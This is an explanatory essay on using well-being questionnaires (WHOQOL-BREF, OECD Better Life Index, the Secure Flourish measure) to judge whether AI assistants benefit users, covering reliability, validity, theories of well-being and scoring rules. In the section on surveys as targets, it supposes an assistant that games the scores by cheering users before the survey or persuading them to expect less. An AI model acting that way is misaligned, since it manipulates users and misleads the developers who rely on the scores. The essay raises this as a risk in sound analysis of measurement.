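# Well-being survey instruments as a working definition of benefit for AI users

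## What it means to define benefit by a survey instrument

Well-being instruments are questionnaires and sets of indicators that researchers and governments use to measure how well people's lives are going. The best known include the World Health Organization's quality-of-life questionnaires (WHOQOL), the Better Life Index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the flourishing measure of the Global Flourishing Study, a large survey running in several countries. Psychologists and statisticians built them to study patients and populations. Now that people consult AI assistants about their health, work and relationships, some researchers propose using such instruments to judge whether an assistant benefits its users.

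Suppose a developer has two versions of an assistant and can release only one. Version A readily agrees with users and reassures them, while version B more often challenges their account of things. Raters who compare single replies side by side prefer A. To find out which version is better for users, the developer proposes randomly assigning several thousand consenting users to A or B and giving everyone a standard well-being questionnaire after two months. The version whose users score higher counts as better.

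The experiment responds to a weakness in ratings of single replies, which miss harm that builds up over repeated use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, describe a user who keeps seeking reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting reply does no harm, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. The paper recommends following up with users days or weeks later and suggests two existing questionnaires for such studies, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers have started asking similar questions. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic researchers studied how the well-being of about 2,000 users of the company's assistant, Claude, related to their use of AI.

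The developer's rule defines benefit operationally, by the procedure for measuring it, much as one might define temperature as whatever a thermometer reads. Whether the rule is a good one depends on the questionnaire and on what the developer takes the score to mean.

### Items, domains and the quality of a score

An instrument is a fixed set of questions or indicators with rules for scoring them. One example is the WHOQOL-BREF, the 26-question short form of the WHO's questionnaire. Each question is called an item, and a group of items about one area of life makes up a domain. "How safe do you feel in your daily life?" and "Have you enough money to meet your needs?" both belong to the environment domain, which also includes items on topics such as housing and transport.

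Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, first check a score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not random error. If each person's observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and an unrelated error *E*, reliability is Var(*T*) / Var(*X*). Nobody can observe *T*, so researchers estimate the ratio indirectly, for instance by asking the same people the same questions twice. *Development of the World Health Organization WHOQOL-BREF Quality of Life Assessment* (Harper, Power and the WHOQOL Group, 1998) reports such a test with 391 people in four cities, at intervals of two to eight weeks. Scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.66 for physical health and 0.87 for environment. The lower figure is hard to interpret because some people's health will really have changed between rounds.

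Error of this kind makes real differences harder for the developer to detect. With a reliability of 0.66, a true gap between A and B of 0.1 standard deviations would appear as about 0.08, and detecting it would take roughly 50% more users than with a perfectly reliable score.

Cronbach's alpha, a second estimate of reliability, requires only one sitting and measures how closely the items in a scale correlate with one another. For *k* items of equal variance with an average correlation *r*, it equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who chat with the companions on Character.AI, averaged six items on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, with an alpha of 0.88 in the first wave and 0.89 in the second. By the formula, 0.88 implies an average correlation of about 0.55. The three-item social relationships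 domain of the WHOQOL-BREF reached only 0.66 in its pilot data, but six items with the same average correlation would have reached about 0.80. Harper and colleagues advise caution about the three-item figure because alpha depends on the number of items as well as the correlation between them.

A survey instrument needs construct validity as well as reliability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score behaves as a measure of the intended concept should. A tape measure gives almost perfectly repeatable heights, but height doesn't measure quality of life. If the WHOQOL-BREF does measure quality of life, ill people should on average score lower than well people, most clearly on physical health. Harper and colleagues found this pattern in the pilot data, where the gap between the groups was about 31 times its standard error for physical health and 6.6 times for environment, with the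 other two domains in between.

Psychometricians now generally treat validation as gathering evidence for a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and avoid calling a questionnaire "valid" without qualification. The WHOQOL Group intended its questions for epidemiological surveys and clinical trials. Evidence that the questions distinguish hospital patients from healthy people does not show that they can distinguish users of version A from users of version B, whose lives may differ only slightly after two months. A developer who wants to use the scores to compare versions has to provide evidence that they can detect such differences.

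### Theories of well-being

The question of what the score should measure is philosophical. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without it actually happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists reply that this reluctance may be a habit that tends to bring pleasure.

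Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. Someone in an experience machine who wants to write a novel only seems to write it, so the desire stays unfulfilled. Economists adopted this view partly because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasures are hard to measure and compare. The view has trouble with desires that seem to do a person no good. Derek Parfit imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If well-being depends on the number of satisfied desires, becoming addicted seems to make a person better off. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed.

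Objective list theorists hold that certain things make a person's life better regardless of how the person feels about them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, gives health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience as typical entries. Critics object that nothing unifies such lists or explains why an entry belongs. Reichlin answers that the goods share a feature, desirability, which is evident in ordinary experience because most people want these things, those who have them find lasting satisfaction in them, and those who lose them miss them badly.

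The choice of theory can change which of the two assistants counts as better. A hedonist would favor whichever assistant leaves users feeling better over time. A desire theorist would look at what users most want from their lives, and a preference for one reply over another is weak evidence of that. On an objective list theory, B could benefit users more by giving them a more accurate picture of their relationships, even if they neither wanted nor enjoyed it.

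A questionnaire with several domains looks most like an objective list theory of well-being. It covers several goods and applies the same ones to everybody, without reducing them to one. Yet most of the answers are self-reports, and the WHOQOL Group defines quality of life as people's own perceptions of their position in life. This fits poorly with a theory that says goods can benefit people who never notice them. Reichlin gives the example of people who have always been free and seldom think about it. Their freedom still makes their lives better, but a questionnaire may pick up little of that benefit.

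The tension eases if one separates the goods from the evidence about them. A person's answer can be evidence of something other than a feeling. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) points out that some self-reports, such as those of income, refer to conditions that others could observe. It also treats subjective well-being as one part of a wider well-being that includes health, safety, and knowledge and skills. So an instrument can take its goods from something like an objective list and still use respondents' answers as evidence of who has them. That evidence is better for some items than for others. For example, people know whether they can pay the rent better than they know whether their friends are loyal.

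Adopting an instrument does not commit anyone to the objective list theory, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes which things make up well-being from why they are good. A hedonist could accept health and friendship as dependable sources of pleasure and use the same questionnaire as a list theorist. This helps a company whose staff and customers are unlikely to agree on a theory, but only to a degree, because instruments measure different things. The PERMA Profiler follows the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The Satisfaction with Life Scale measures only how content people are with their lives overall. If version A's users were more content and version B's users had better relationships, the two questionnaires could rank the versions in opposite orders.

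### List, gauge and target

People who recommend well-being instruments for AI can have different uses in mind. The most modest is to treat the instrument as a list of which goods matter. A developer might take headings such as health, friendships and sense of purpose from a published measure and instruct an assistant to keep them in view when giving advice. Nobody has to fill in a questionnaire, and the developer assumes only that the headings cover a reasonable part of what makes a life go well. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, draws on flourishing research in this way to describe what AI should support: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

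A developer comparing two versions of an assistant needs a way to measure how users are faring. A survey used for this must meet every requirement for serving as a list of goods, and its scores must also track those goods closely enough to show a difference between groups of users. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,025 Americans about AI's influence on their lives, using the Harvard Flourishing Index. About 79% reported a positive influence on life overall and about 4% a negative one. These results are encouraging, but people's opinion that AI has helped them is weaker evidence than a comparison of well-being scores between people with and without the assistant.

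If users' survey scores were the target, the developer would train the assistant to maximise them. This adds another assumption to the earlier ones, that the scores will keep tracking the goods once a capable system is working to raise them. An assistant might learn to cheer people up shortly before the survey, or to persuade them to expect less from life, which would raise their scores without improving their health, work or friendships. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

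Anderson and colleagues show how easily a measure can become a target. They propose using follow-up measures first for evaluation and then, "where validated, as training signals". Validation is the hardest part, because it can't rest on evidence collected when nobody was trying to raise the scores. A survey can also become a target without anyone deciding to make it one. Using the questionnaire once to choose between two candidates is still measurement, but a team that tests new candidates every week and always keeps the top scorer is optimising for the score, even if the score never enters the training code.

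Each use of the survey, first as a list, then as a gauge and then as a target, adds assumptions to those of the use before it, so an objection to one use also applies to the later ones but not necessarily to the earlier ones. Evidence that an assistant can game the questionnaire counts against using it as a target, but it could still be a gauge for systems that nobody has tuned to it. Evidence that people misjudge their own lives counts against both the gauge and the target, but friendship may still belong on the list. An objection to the list itself, for example that it omits knowledge, affects all three uses. Laukkonen and colleagues take a similarly mixed position. They want human flourishing to be a technical target for AI research but warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise, because they think people should direct their own lives.

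### The case for borrowing an instrument

A developer that wrote its own definition of benefit, instead of using an existing survey, would have an interest in the result. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction even when a user would be better off with less of it. In their view, the realistic alternative to measuring well-being imperfectly is to keep optimising for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody outside the company audits. A questionnaire that other people wrote for other purposes is harder for the developer to skew in its product's favour.

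The WHOQOL-BREF is also ready to use. The University of Connecticut's fact sheet, *World Health Organization Quality of Life Scale (WHOQOL-BREF)*, lists more than seventy language versions and no fee. The instrument has been tested far more thoroughly than a product team would test its own metric. Harper and colleagues selected the items with data from 4,802 people in a pilot and 4,104 in a field trial, then checked the selection on 2,369 more people from five centres that had taken no part in the pilot. They also reported that their four-domain model at first scored 0.87 for fit in the new centres, below the usual threshold of 0.90, and that they had to adjust it.

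The OECD revises its questions in a similarly open way. The annex to its guidelines (OECD, 2025) describes a public conference, an advisory group of more than twenty experts and oversight by a committee on statistics. In the annex, the OECD also discusses Bond and Lang's prominent 2019 critique of subjective survey data and sides with the economists and psychologists who have answered it. The guidelines tell survey designers not to change the wording of the questions or the answer scale. A developer that follows this instruction cannot adjust the questions until its product looks good. It can also compare its users with national populations, since close to 90% of OECD countries collect data on life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys.

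Because the wording is fixed and the scoring rules are public, an outside researcher could also check the developer's results by recruiting users of both versions and giving them the same questionnaire. Anderson and colleagues want providers to rerun the same well-being evaluations after every major model update, and to disclose what each mode of a system is optimised for, so that auditors can compare its behaviour with that aim. Both requests would make little sense if the measure changed from one release to the next.

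The testing behind an established survey instrument is a good reason to prefer it to a home-made one as a list of what matters or a gauge of how users are doing. It is a much weaker reason to use the instrument as a target, because none of the testing involved a system that was trying to raise the scores. A developer that borrows an instrument also still has discretion, since it could try several and report the one that makes its product look best, unless it names its choice before the data come in. It also adopts the judgement of the people who decided what the instrument asks about. For the WHOQOL, researchers at fifteen field centres had to agree on which parts of life matter before anyone could write a question.

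## How three instruments chose their lists of goods

### WHOQOL: focus groups in fifteen centres

Work on the WHOQOL began in 1991, when the World Health Organization's Division of Mental Health held a meeting of anthropologists, psychologists, clinicians and policy makers in Geneva. *Developing methods for assessing quality of life in different cultural settings* (Skevington, Sartorius and colleagues, 2004) gives mainly medical reasons for the project. The organisers hoped that a quality-of-life measure would make doctors listen more to their patients, and they wanted to judge treatments by their effect on patients' lives as well as on disease. The participants used their professional experience and cultural backgrounds to draw up a list of 134 "facets" of life, such as fatigue or the ability to move around, and grouped them into seven domains.

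The researchers defined quality of life by people's own perceptions, which depend on their goals, their standards and the values of their culture. On this definition, two people with the same illness can differ in quality of life without either being mistaken. Skevington and colleagues explain that the group therefore decided against adding up symptoms, since a count doesn't show what the symptoms mean to the person who has them.

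The definition also affected how the researchers built the questionnaire. *The World Health Organization Quality of Life Assessment (WHOQOL)* (WHOQOL Group, 1998) describes how 15 centres developed it at the same time, among them Bangkok, Harare, Madras, Panama City, Seattle and Tokyo. A questionnaire written in one country and translated for the others would have reflected its writers' idea of a good life. The organisers picked places that differed in industrialisation, health services, religion and the role of the family.

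Each centre ran separate focus groups of patients, healthy people and health workers. Participants first talked freely about what contributes to quality of life. The researchers then showed them a list compiled from existing questionnaires and asked whether anything on it also mattered to them. The researchers had left spirituality, religion and personal beliefs out of their draft, but added a domain for them after people in many centres brought them up.

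Panels of experts and lay people in 11 centres then wrote up to 12 questions per facet in their own languages. This produced about 1,800 questions, or 2,500 by Skevington and colleagues' count. The researchers removed near-duplicates and unsuitable questions, which left about 1,000. The lead researcher in each centre ranked these by how much they would reveal about a person's quality of life in that culture, and the group used the combined rankings to select 236 questions on 29 facets for a pilot.

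Skevington and colleagues describe the WHOQOL as designed "by the users for the users". This is partly true, since focus groups put spirituality on the list, but researchers supplied the first list of facets and did the final ranking. Most of the participants were also in contact with health services, so people who rarely see a doctor had less influence on the result.

### WHOQOL: from 236 questions to 26

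The researchers planned to test the 236 questions on at least 300 adults in each centre, 250 of them with a disease or impairment and 50 healthy. Every centre except Tokyo, which recruited 286, reached 300, although in Melbourne only about 70% of the participants were ill. The researchers then flagged a question as weak if two neighbouring points on its five-point answer scale attracted fewer than 10% of responses between them, because this meant the answers were bunched together. They also checked that each question correlated at 0.4 or more with its own facet, that it didn't overlap too much with other facets, and that ill and healthy people answered it differently. They kept a facet only if its average importance rating was at least 3 out of 5 in eight or more of the 15 countries.

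The group dropped some questions that sound central to a good life. It cut "How happy are you?" because the question overlapped with other facets, and "How much do you like your work?" because the question did not separate ill people from healthy ones. The group also dropped five whole facets: the senses, the capacity to communicate, dependence on alcohol, tobacco or drugs, satisfaction with work, and the burden of caring for others.

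A good can fail such tests and still be important. A question can't distinguish between people who nearly all give the same answer, however much its subject matters to them. Liking one's job may matter equally to ill and healthy people, in which case comparing the two groups won't show that it matters. The WHOQOL Group says that its core set should not be taken to exclude other aspects of quality of life, and it proposes extra modules for people to whom the dropped subjects matter, such as those with sensory or communication difficulties. Centres could also add national questions, such as Thailand's on how well people could rid themselves of negative feelings through meditation.

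A facet's heading can include something its questions don't measure, as happened with freedom. The pilot contained the question "How would you rate your level of freedom?", but the researchers dropped it because the answers bunched together. The four remaining questions in that facet are all about safety. Yet Harper and colleagues list the facet in the short form as "Freedom, physical safety and security", with a single question about feeling safe in daily life. A developer that copied this heading into an assistant's instructions would be telling the assistant to care about users' freedom, but would learn almost nothing about that freedom by giving users the questionnaire.

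In the pilot, the researchers also compared questions about how a person functions, such as "How well do you sleep?", with questions about satisfaction, such as "How satisfied are you with your sleep?" Within a facet, answers to the two types almost always correlated above 0.8, so the group stopped distinguishing between them. Because the answers were so closely correlated, the questionnaire offers no separate check on whether someone's satisfaction matches their condition. The correlation also doesn't show that people who report sleeping well actually do, since both answers come from the same person at the same sitting.

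After these cuts, the WHOQOL-100 had four questions for each of 24 facets and four general ones. The researchers also reconsidered how to group the facets. Experts had placed sexual activity in the physical domain, for example, but in people's answers it correlated at only 0.16 with the rest of that domain and at 0.41 with social relationships, so the researchers moved it there.

The researchers reduced the pilot's six domains to four after a factor analysis, which finds facets whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They found four such groups in a random half of the pilot sample. Physical health merged with level of independence, which covers things like mobility and the capacity to work, and spirituality joined the psychological domain. The other two domains were social relationships and environment. On an index of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual threshold, the four-domain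 model scored 0.853 on the whole sample and the six-domain model scored 0.832. Harper and colleagues later got 0.906 for four domains on the same pilot data, using only one question per facet.

The WHOQOL's four domains are therefore a reasonable way to group answers, but they are too broad to be a useful list of goods. "Environment" alone covers money, transport, noise, medical care and leisure. The 24 facets are a better guide to what the WHOQOL includes in a good life.

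Harper and colleagues made the 26-question WHOQOL-BREF by choosing the question from each of the WHOQOL-100's 24 facets that correlated best with the total score. A panel then replaced three environment questions because they were too close to the psychological domain, and three others because another question captured the facet better. The remaining two questions are general ones, on overall quality of life and on health. The short form covers all 24 facets, but in much less detail. On personal relationships, for instance, the WHOQOL-100 has questions about loneliness, family, satisfaction with relationships and the ability to support others, while the short form has a single question.

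Both forms ask about the past two weeks. Skevington and colleagues report that the group chose this period partly because people remember their health less well over a longer time. If a developer surveys users two months after assigning them to an assistant, the answers will describe only the last two weeks.

### The Better Life Index

The Better Life Index grew out of dissatisfaction with gross domestic product (GDP) as a measure of how a society is doing. Around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, many people felt that economic statistics did not reflect their circumstances. In 2009 a commission convened by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy, and named after the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, recommended broader measures of progress. The OECD's 2011 brochure *Measuring well-being and progress* cites the commission's recommendations, earlier OECD work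 and national projects as the basis of the organisation's framework. The OECD launched the index in May 2011, at its fiftieth anniversary, with data on 34 countries.

The framework has eleven dimensions. Income and wealth, work and job quality, and housing describe material conditions. Health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, subjective well-being and safety come under quality of life. Work-life balance, social connections and civic engagement concern people's relationships with those around them. The OECD has renamed several dimensions since 2011, when safety was "personal security" and knowledge and skills was "education and skills", but there are still eleven. The wider framework also tracks the natural, economic, human and social resources that future well-being depends on, while the index covers only how people live now.

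For each dimension, the OECD needed statistics that countries could supply. Durand (2015) reports that it chose them according to international measurement standards and in consultation with experts and national statistical offices. The *Reader's guide* to the 2024 edition of the OECD's report *How's Life?* explains how 24 headline indicators are chosen from more than 80. The OECD looks for balance across the dimensions, relevance to policy, use in other well-being projects and good statistical quality, which includes regular updates and data from most member countries. Eleven of the headline indicators are national averages, such as life expectancy and household income. The other 13 describe inequality or deprivation, such as the gender wage gap and the share of people with nobody to turn to in times of trouble.

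These criteria partly reflect what is convenient to measure. The OECD's larger collection used to include an indicator of poor households without an indoor flushing toilet. The OECD removed it because its source had stopped producing the figures, now that nearly everyone in European member countries has such a toilet. Indoor toilets still matter, but a good that almost everyone has makes a poor statistic, as with the bunched answers in the WHOQOL pilot.

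In 2025 the OECD updated the index to match changes to the framework, and the index now uses the 24 headline indicators. That set has changed since 2020. Deaths from suicide, alcohol abuse and drug overdose have replaced the gap in life expectancy between education groups, and exposure to extreme heat has replaced access to green space. The OECD warns that different versions of the index are not comparable, so anyone who borrows its list should say which version they used.

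The index describes countries, so people can't fill it in about their own lives. Visitors to the website choose how much weight each dimension gets, but the figures are national, and some, such as the homicide rate and the gender wage gap, can't be measured for one person. Other indicators start as survey answers but are reported as averages. The OECD gives average life satisfaction across its members in 2023 as 7.3 out of 10, which can't be used to work out how satisfied a particular user is. The data are also updated too slowly to judge a new product, even at the national level. The indicators of time off, social interaction and total working hours rely on time-use surveys, which most countries last ran before 2018.

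The index is still usable as a list. If someone asked an assistant to help them choose between jobs in two cities, the assistant could use the eleven dimensions as a reminder to raise housing costs, air quality, working hours and distance from friends, as well as salary.

### Questions from the OECD for individuals

A developer that wants OECD questions for individual users has to turn to the organisation's guidelines on measuring subjective well-being, which are written for national statistical offices. One chapter, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), recommends three core questions that take about a minute in all. They ask how satisfied people are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt over the past seven days. The OECD selected questions for their statistical record, brevity, consistency with earlier surveys and relevance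 to policy, and wanted each of the three to add something the others did not.

A longer module asks about satisfaction with particular parts of life: standard of living, health, achievements, personal relationships, safety, community, future security, free time, the local environment and, for people with a job, work. This list is closer to the dimensions of the index but cannot replace them, since none of the questions deals directly with housing, knowledge or civic engagement. The OECD also distinguishes satisfaction with an area from the outcome itself, because a person can be satisfied with poor health or dissatisfied with good health.

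Another module, on emotions, measures how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt the day before. The OECD advises against using it in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and prefers at least 5,000, because any one person may have had an unusual day, and unusual days average out only in a large sample. A company comparing two assistants might need thousands of users in each group to learn much from the answers.

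### The flourishing measure

The flourishing measure started with an argument that the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele made in *On the promotion of human flourishing* (2017). He complains that empirical studies usually look at narrow outcomes, such as a single disease or income. Broader psychological scales tend to omit health and virtue. Asking about satisfaction with life as a whole lets people weigh its parts as they see fit. VanderWeele thinks even this falls short, because people could be satisfied with life and yet be "utterly depraved", lack meaningful relationships or depend entirely on narcotics, and few of us would say they were flourishing.

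VanderWeele understands flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. Since people disagree about what such a life contains, he looks for common ground and suggests two criteria for including a domain in a survey. People must generally regard it as an end in itself, and nearly everyone must want it. He argues that five domains meet both: being happy and satisfied with one's life, health of body and mind, a sense of meaning, good character, and close relationships with other people.

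The criteria are useful for testing a proposed good, but they don't produce a complete list, and VanderWeele doesn't claim that they do. He notes that a religious person would almost certainly add communion with God, but it doesn't qualify for a list meant for everyone, because the criteria require that nearly everyone want each good. Other goods outside the five might well meet the criteria, such as knowledge, since many people want to understand the world for its own sake.

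In an interview, Harvard Chan School's *Human flourishing and public health*, VanderWeele says that "pretty much everyone" wants to be happy and healthy, to be a good person, and to have a sense of purpose and good relationships. He offers no survey evidence that people want all five domains this widely. The claim is hard to dispute for health and relationships. It is more doubtful for character, since some people value honesty in others more than in themselves, or mainly want to be thought good.

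Money does not meet the first criterion, because people generally want it for what it makes possible. VanderWeele nevertheless added financial and material stability as a sixth domain because he thought the other goods were unlikely to last without it. He proposed two versions of the measure, "Flourish" with the first five domains and "Secure Flourish" with all six. He considers Flourish more satisfactory in theory, but Secure Flourish probably more useful in practice because it is likely to indicate how someone will fare over a longer time.

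Each domain has two questions, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. VanderWeele took most of them from existing surveys, including those of the OECD and the British government, so that researchers could compare results. The questions on relationships came from a British campaign against loneliness. Only the two on character were new, because he found essentially no short questions about virtue in general. He intended one, "I always act to promote good in all circumstances," to reflect prudence and justice, and the other, about giving up happiness now for greater happiness later, to reflect courage and moderation. He concedes that the choice of questions is somewhat arbitrary and that measures of virtue and meaning still need considerable work.

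The Global Flourishing Study then adopted the 12 questions of Secure Flourish. Harvard Chan School's *Measuring a life well lived* reports that the study's first wave, in 2022 and 2023, covered more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. Harvard and Baylor University run the study with the polling company Gallup and the Center for Open Science, and they have made the data public. They plan to survey participants every year through 2027. *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* counts 109 distinct questions, including these 12 and others on politics, religion and community.

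The annual follow-up addresses a problem VanderWeele raises in his 2017 paper. If married people are happier than single people, marriage may make people happy, or happy people may be more likely to marry. Researchers can't tell which from surveying people once, but if they follow the same people for years, they can see what changed first.

The panel's 200,000 members answered questions about six domains that VanderWeele had already chosen, whereas the WHOQOL's focus groups added goods to its list. A panel that large gives good estimates of how people score on the six domains, but its size isn't evidence that VanderWeele chose the right ones.

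### The three lists compared

All three instruments include health, relationships, money and safety, along with at least one question about how people feel about their lives. This agreement is encouraging because the instruments come from a health organisation, an economic organisation and an epidemiologist interested in virtue, but they were not developed independently. The WHOQOL's focus groups saw a list drawn from earlier questionnaires, and the OECD favours indicators that other well-being projects already use. VanderWeele's flourishing measure borrows questions from the OECD, including the first two in its core module, on life satisfaction and on doing worthwhile things, which it repeats word for word.

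The differences mostly follow from what each instrument was for. Only the WHOQOL, with its background in medicine, covers dependence on medication, body image and sexual activity. The OECD advises governments, and its list is the only one that includes voting and having a say in what the government does. Character appears only in the flourishing measure, because VanderWeele took it from a philosophical tradition going back to Aristotle.

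These differences could affect the advice an assistant gives. Suppose a nurse finds out that a colleague has falsified patient records and asks an assistant whether to report it. An assistant using the WHOQOL's facets might bring up stress, sleep and the nurse's relationships at work, while one using the OECD's dimensions would focus on job security and income. All of these are relevant, but most favour keeping quiet. Only VanderWeele's list would prompt the assistant to consider what keeping quiet would mean for the nurse's character.

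Money also has a different status in each list. The WHOQOL includes financial resources as one of eight facets of a person's environment. The OECD counts income and wealth as a separate dimension of well-being. VanderWeele treats financial stability as a means of protecting other goods. On his view, a large raise would therefore do little for someone already financially secure, and could leave them worse off if it took them away from their friends.

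A developer that only wants a list of goods can combine the three instruments' lists, since it doesn't have to turn the result into a score. The main drawback is that a longer list gives an assistant more considerations to balance. To find out how users are doing, the developer would have to use the WHOQOL-BREF, the flourishing questions or the OECD's survey modules, because the Better Life Index has no questions for an individual to answer. The table groups the contents of the three instruments by subject.

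| | WHOQOL-BREF | Better Life Index (2025) | Secure Flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A person, over the past two weeks | A country | A person, mostly at present |
| Size | 26 questions: 24 facets in four domains, plus two general questions | 24 indicators in 11 dimensions | 12 questions in six domains |
| How the goods were chosen | Focus groups, researchers' rankings and statistical tests | Expert commission, consultation and available statistics | One researcher's argument from two criteria |
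| Physical health | Pain, energy, sleep, mobility, daily activities, reliance on medication | Life expectancy; deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs | Self-rated physical health |
| Feelings and satisfaction | Positive feelings, negative feelings, self-esteem, body image | Life satisfaction; share of people with more negative than positive feelings | Life satisfaction, happiness, self-rated mental health |
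| Meaning | Spirituality, religion and personal beliefs | – | Doing worthwhile things; understanding one's purpose |
| Character | – | – | Promoting good; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Personal relationships, social support, sexual activity | Time spent with others; lack of social support | Two questions on contentment with relationships |
| Knowledge | Thinking and memory; access to information and skills | Maths scores at age 15; share of students with low skills | – |
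| Work | Capacity to work | Employment, gender wage gap, long paid hours | – |
| Money | Financial resources | Household income, household wealth, income inequality | Worry about monthly expenses |
| Safety and housing | Physical safety; home environment | Homicides, gender gap in feeling safe, housing costs, overcrowding | Worry about safety, food or housing |
| Surroundings and services | Pollution, noise and climate; transport; health and social care | Air pollution, extreme heat | – |
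| Free time | Leisure | Time off; gender gap in total hours worked | – |
| Civic life | – | Voter turnout; having no say in government | – |

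## How answers become a single score

A developer that gives users a questionnaire has to combine thousands of answers before it can compare two assistants. Each instrument comes with scoring rules. The arithmetic is simple, but the rules include value judgments, such as how much better someone's friendships must be to make up for worse health.

### Domain scores in the WHOQOL-BREF

People answer each question in the WHOQOL-BREF on a scale from 1 to 5. The best answer is 5, except on the three questions about pain, the need for medical treatment, and negative feelings. The WHO's manual, *WHOQOL-BREF* (Harper, 1996), tells researchers to subtract these three answers from 6, so that a higher number always means a better quality of life. They then average the answers within each domain and multiply by 4, which gives a score between 4 and 20 that is comparable with scores from the longer WHOQOL-100.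 To convert this to a scale from 0 to 100, they subtract 4, divide by 16 and multiply by 100.

For example, someone whose pain hinders them a little (2, reversed to 4) and who needs no treatment (1, reversed to 5) might answer 3 for energy, 5 for getting around, 2 for sleep, 4 for daily activities and 3 for capacity to work. These seven answers in the physical health domain average 3.71, which becomes 14.9 and then about 68 out of 100. The manual's conversion table for scoring by hand rounds 14.9 to 15 first and so gives 69.

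Rounding matters more in the three-question social relationships domain. A one-step change in one answer moves the exact score by 8.3 points, but the table score by either 6 or 13. A developer that scored one group by computer and the other from the table could accidentally create a small difference between their scores.

If someone skips a question, researchers fill the gap with the average of the person's other answers in the same domain. A user who leaves out the question about their sex life, for example, gets the average of their answers about personal relationships and support from friends. Harper advises discarding a questionnaire if more than 20% of the answers are missing.

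The manual has no formula for an overall total. Harper describes the four domain scores as a profile, and researchers examine the two general questions separately. A developer that wants a single number has to invent a rule, and two reasonable rules can rank the same products differently. Suppose version B's users score 4 points higher than version A's on social relationships, version A's users score 3 points higher on environment, and the other two domain scores are equal. If the developer averages the four domains, B scores a quarter of a point higher. If it averages the 24 questions instead, A scores half a point higher, because environment has eight questions and social relationships has only three.

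### The mean in the flourishing measure

No answers on the flourishing measure need to be reversed, since 10 is the best answer to all 12 questions, including the two about money worries. The overall score is the average of the 12 answers. Some researchers report the sum instead, which runs from 0 to 120, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains. Averaging the six domain scores gives the same result as averaging the 12 answers, since each domain has two questions.

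The Human Flourishing Program, which publishes the measure, calls the average a "crude assessment" in *Our Flourishing Measures* and recommends reporting the domains separately because they can change differently. VanderWeele's introductory booklet, *Human Flourishing*, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scores in the United States for happiness, health and financial stability fell far more than those for meaning, character or relationships. The average would have shown a decline but not which domains had fallen most.

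Including a domain can change the results a good deal. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) calculated national averages with and without the two financial questions. Brazil averaged 7.63 and Sweden 7.04 without them, but Sweden moved slightly ahead, at 7.10 to 7.02, when they were included. Including them also moved India from twelfth to nineteenth of the 22 countries. Leaving out a domain gives it a weight of zero, so even a plain average depends on a choice of weights.

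### Scaling and weighting in the Better Life Index

The Better Life Index has to combine figures in different units, such as dollars, years and homicides. The OECD first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1:

(country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The OECD Better Life Index converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. For something bad, such as homicide, it subtracts the result from 1. It then averages the indicators within each dimension, so the score for work and job quality is the average of the converted figures for employment, the gender wage gap and long paid hours. Visitors to the website rate the importance of each of the 11 dimensions from 0 to 10, starting from a default of 5, and the site divides each rating by the sum of the ratings to get its weight. Someone who raises knowledge and skills to 10 and leaves the rest at 5 gives it a weight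 of 10/60, or 16.7%, and the weight of every other dimension drops from 9.1% to 8.3%.

The conversion makes each score depend on which other countries are in the data, and it can make small differences look large. *OECD's "Better Life Index"* (Kasparian and Rolland, 2012) examined the original index, which used the same method on a scale from 0 to 10. Countries differed very little in the time people had for leisure and personal care, yet Mexico scored 0 because it was about two hours a week behind the best country.

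Kasparian and Rolland also point out that a change in one country can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose figures for jobs and air quality both run from 0 to 100 across countries. Country P has 60 for jobs and 40 for air, and country Q has 45 and 60, so Q leads by 52.5 to 50 on average. Then the country with the worst jobs figure improves from 0 to 40 but stays the worst. The jobs scale now starts at 40, so P's 60 becomes 33 and Q's 45 becomes 8. P leads by 37 to 34, although nothing has changed in either country.

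If a developer scaled three versions of its assistant against each other in this way, dropping one could change which of the other two came first. The WHOQOL-BREF and the flourishing measure avoid this problem because the ends of their scales are fixed answers, such as "very dissatisfied" or "completely satisfied".

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted average, the weights are exchange rates between goods. If relationships have a weight of 0.2 and health has a weight of 0.1, a gain of one point in relationships makes up for a loss of two points in health. The rate is the same for someone in excellent health as for someone who can barely get out of bed.

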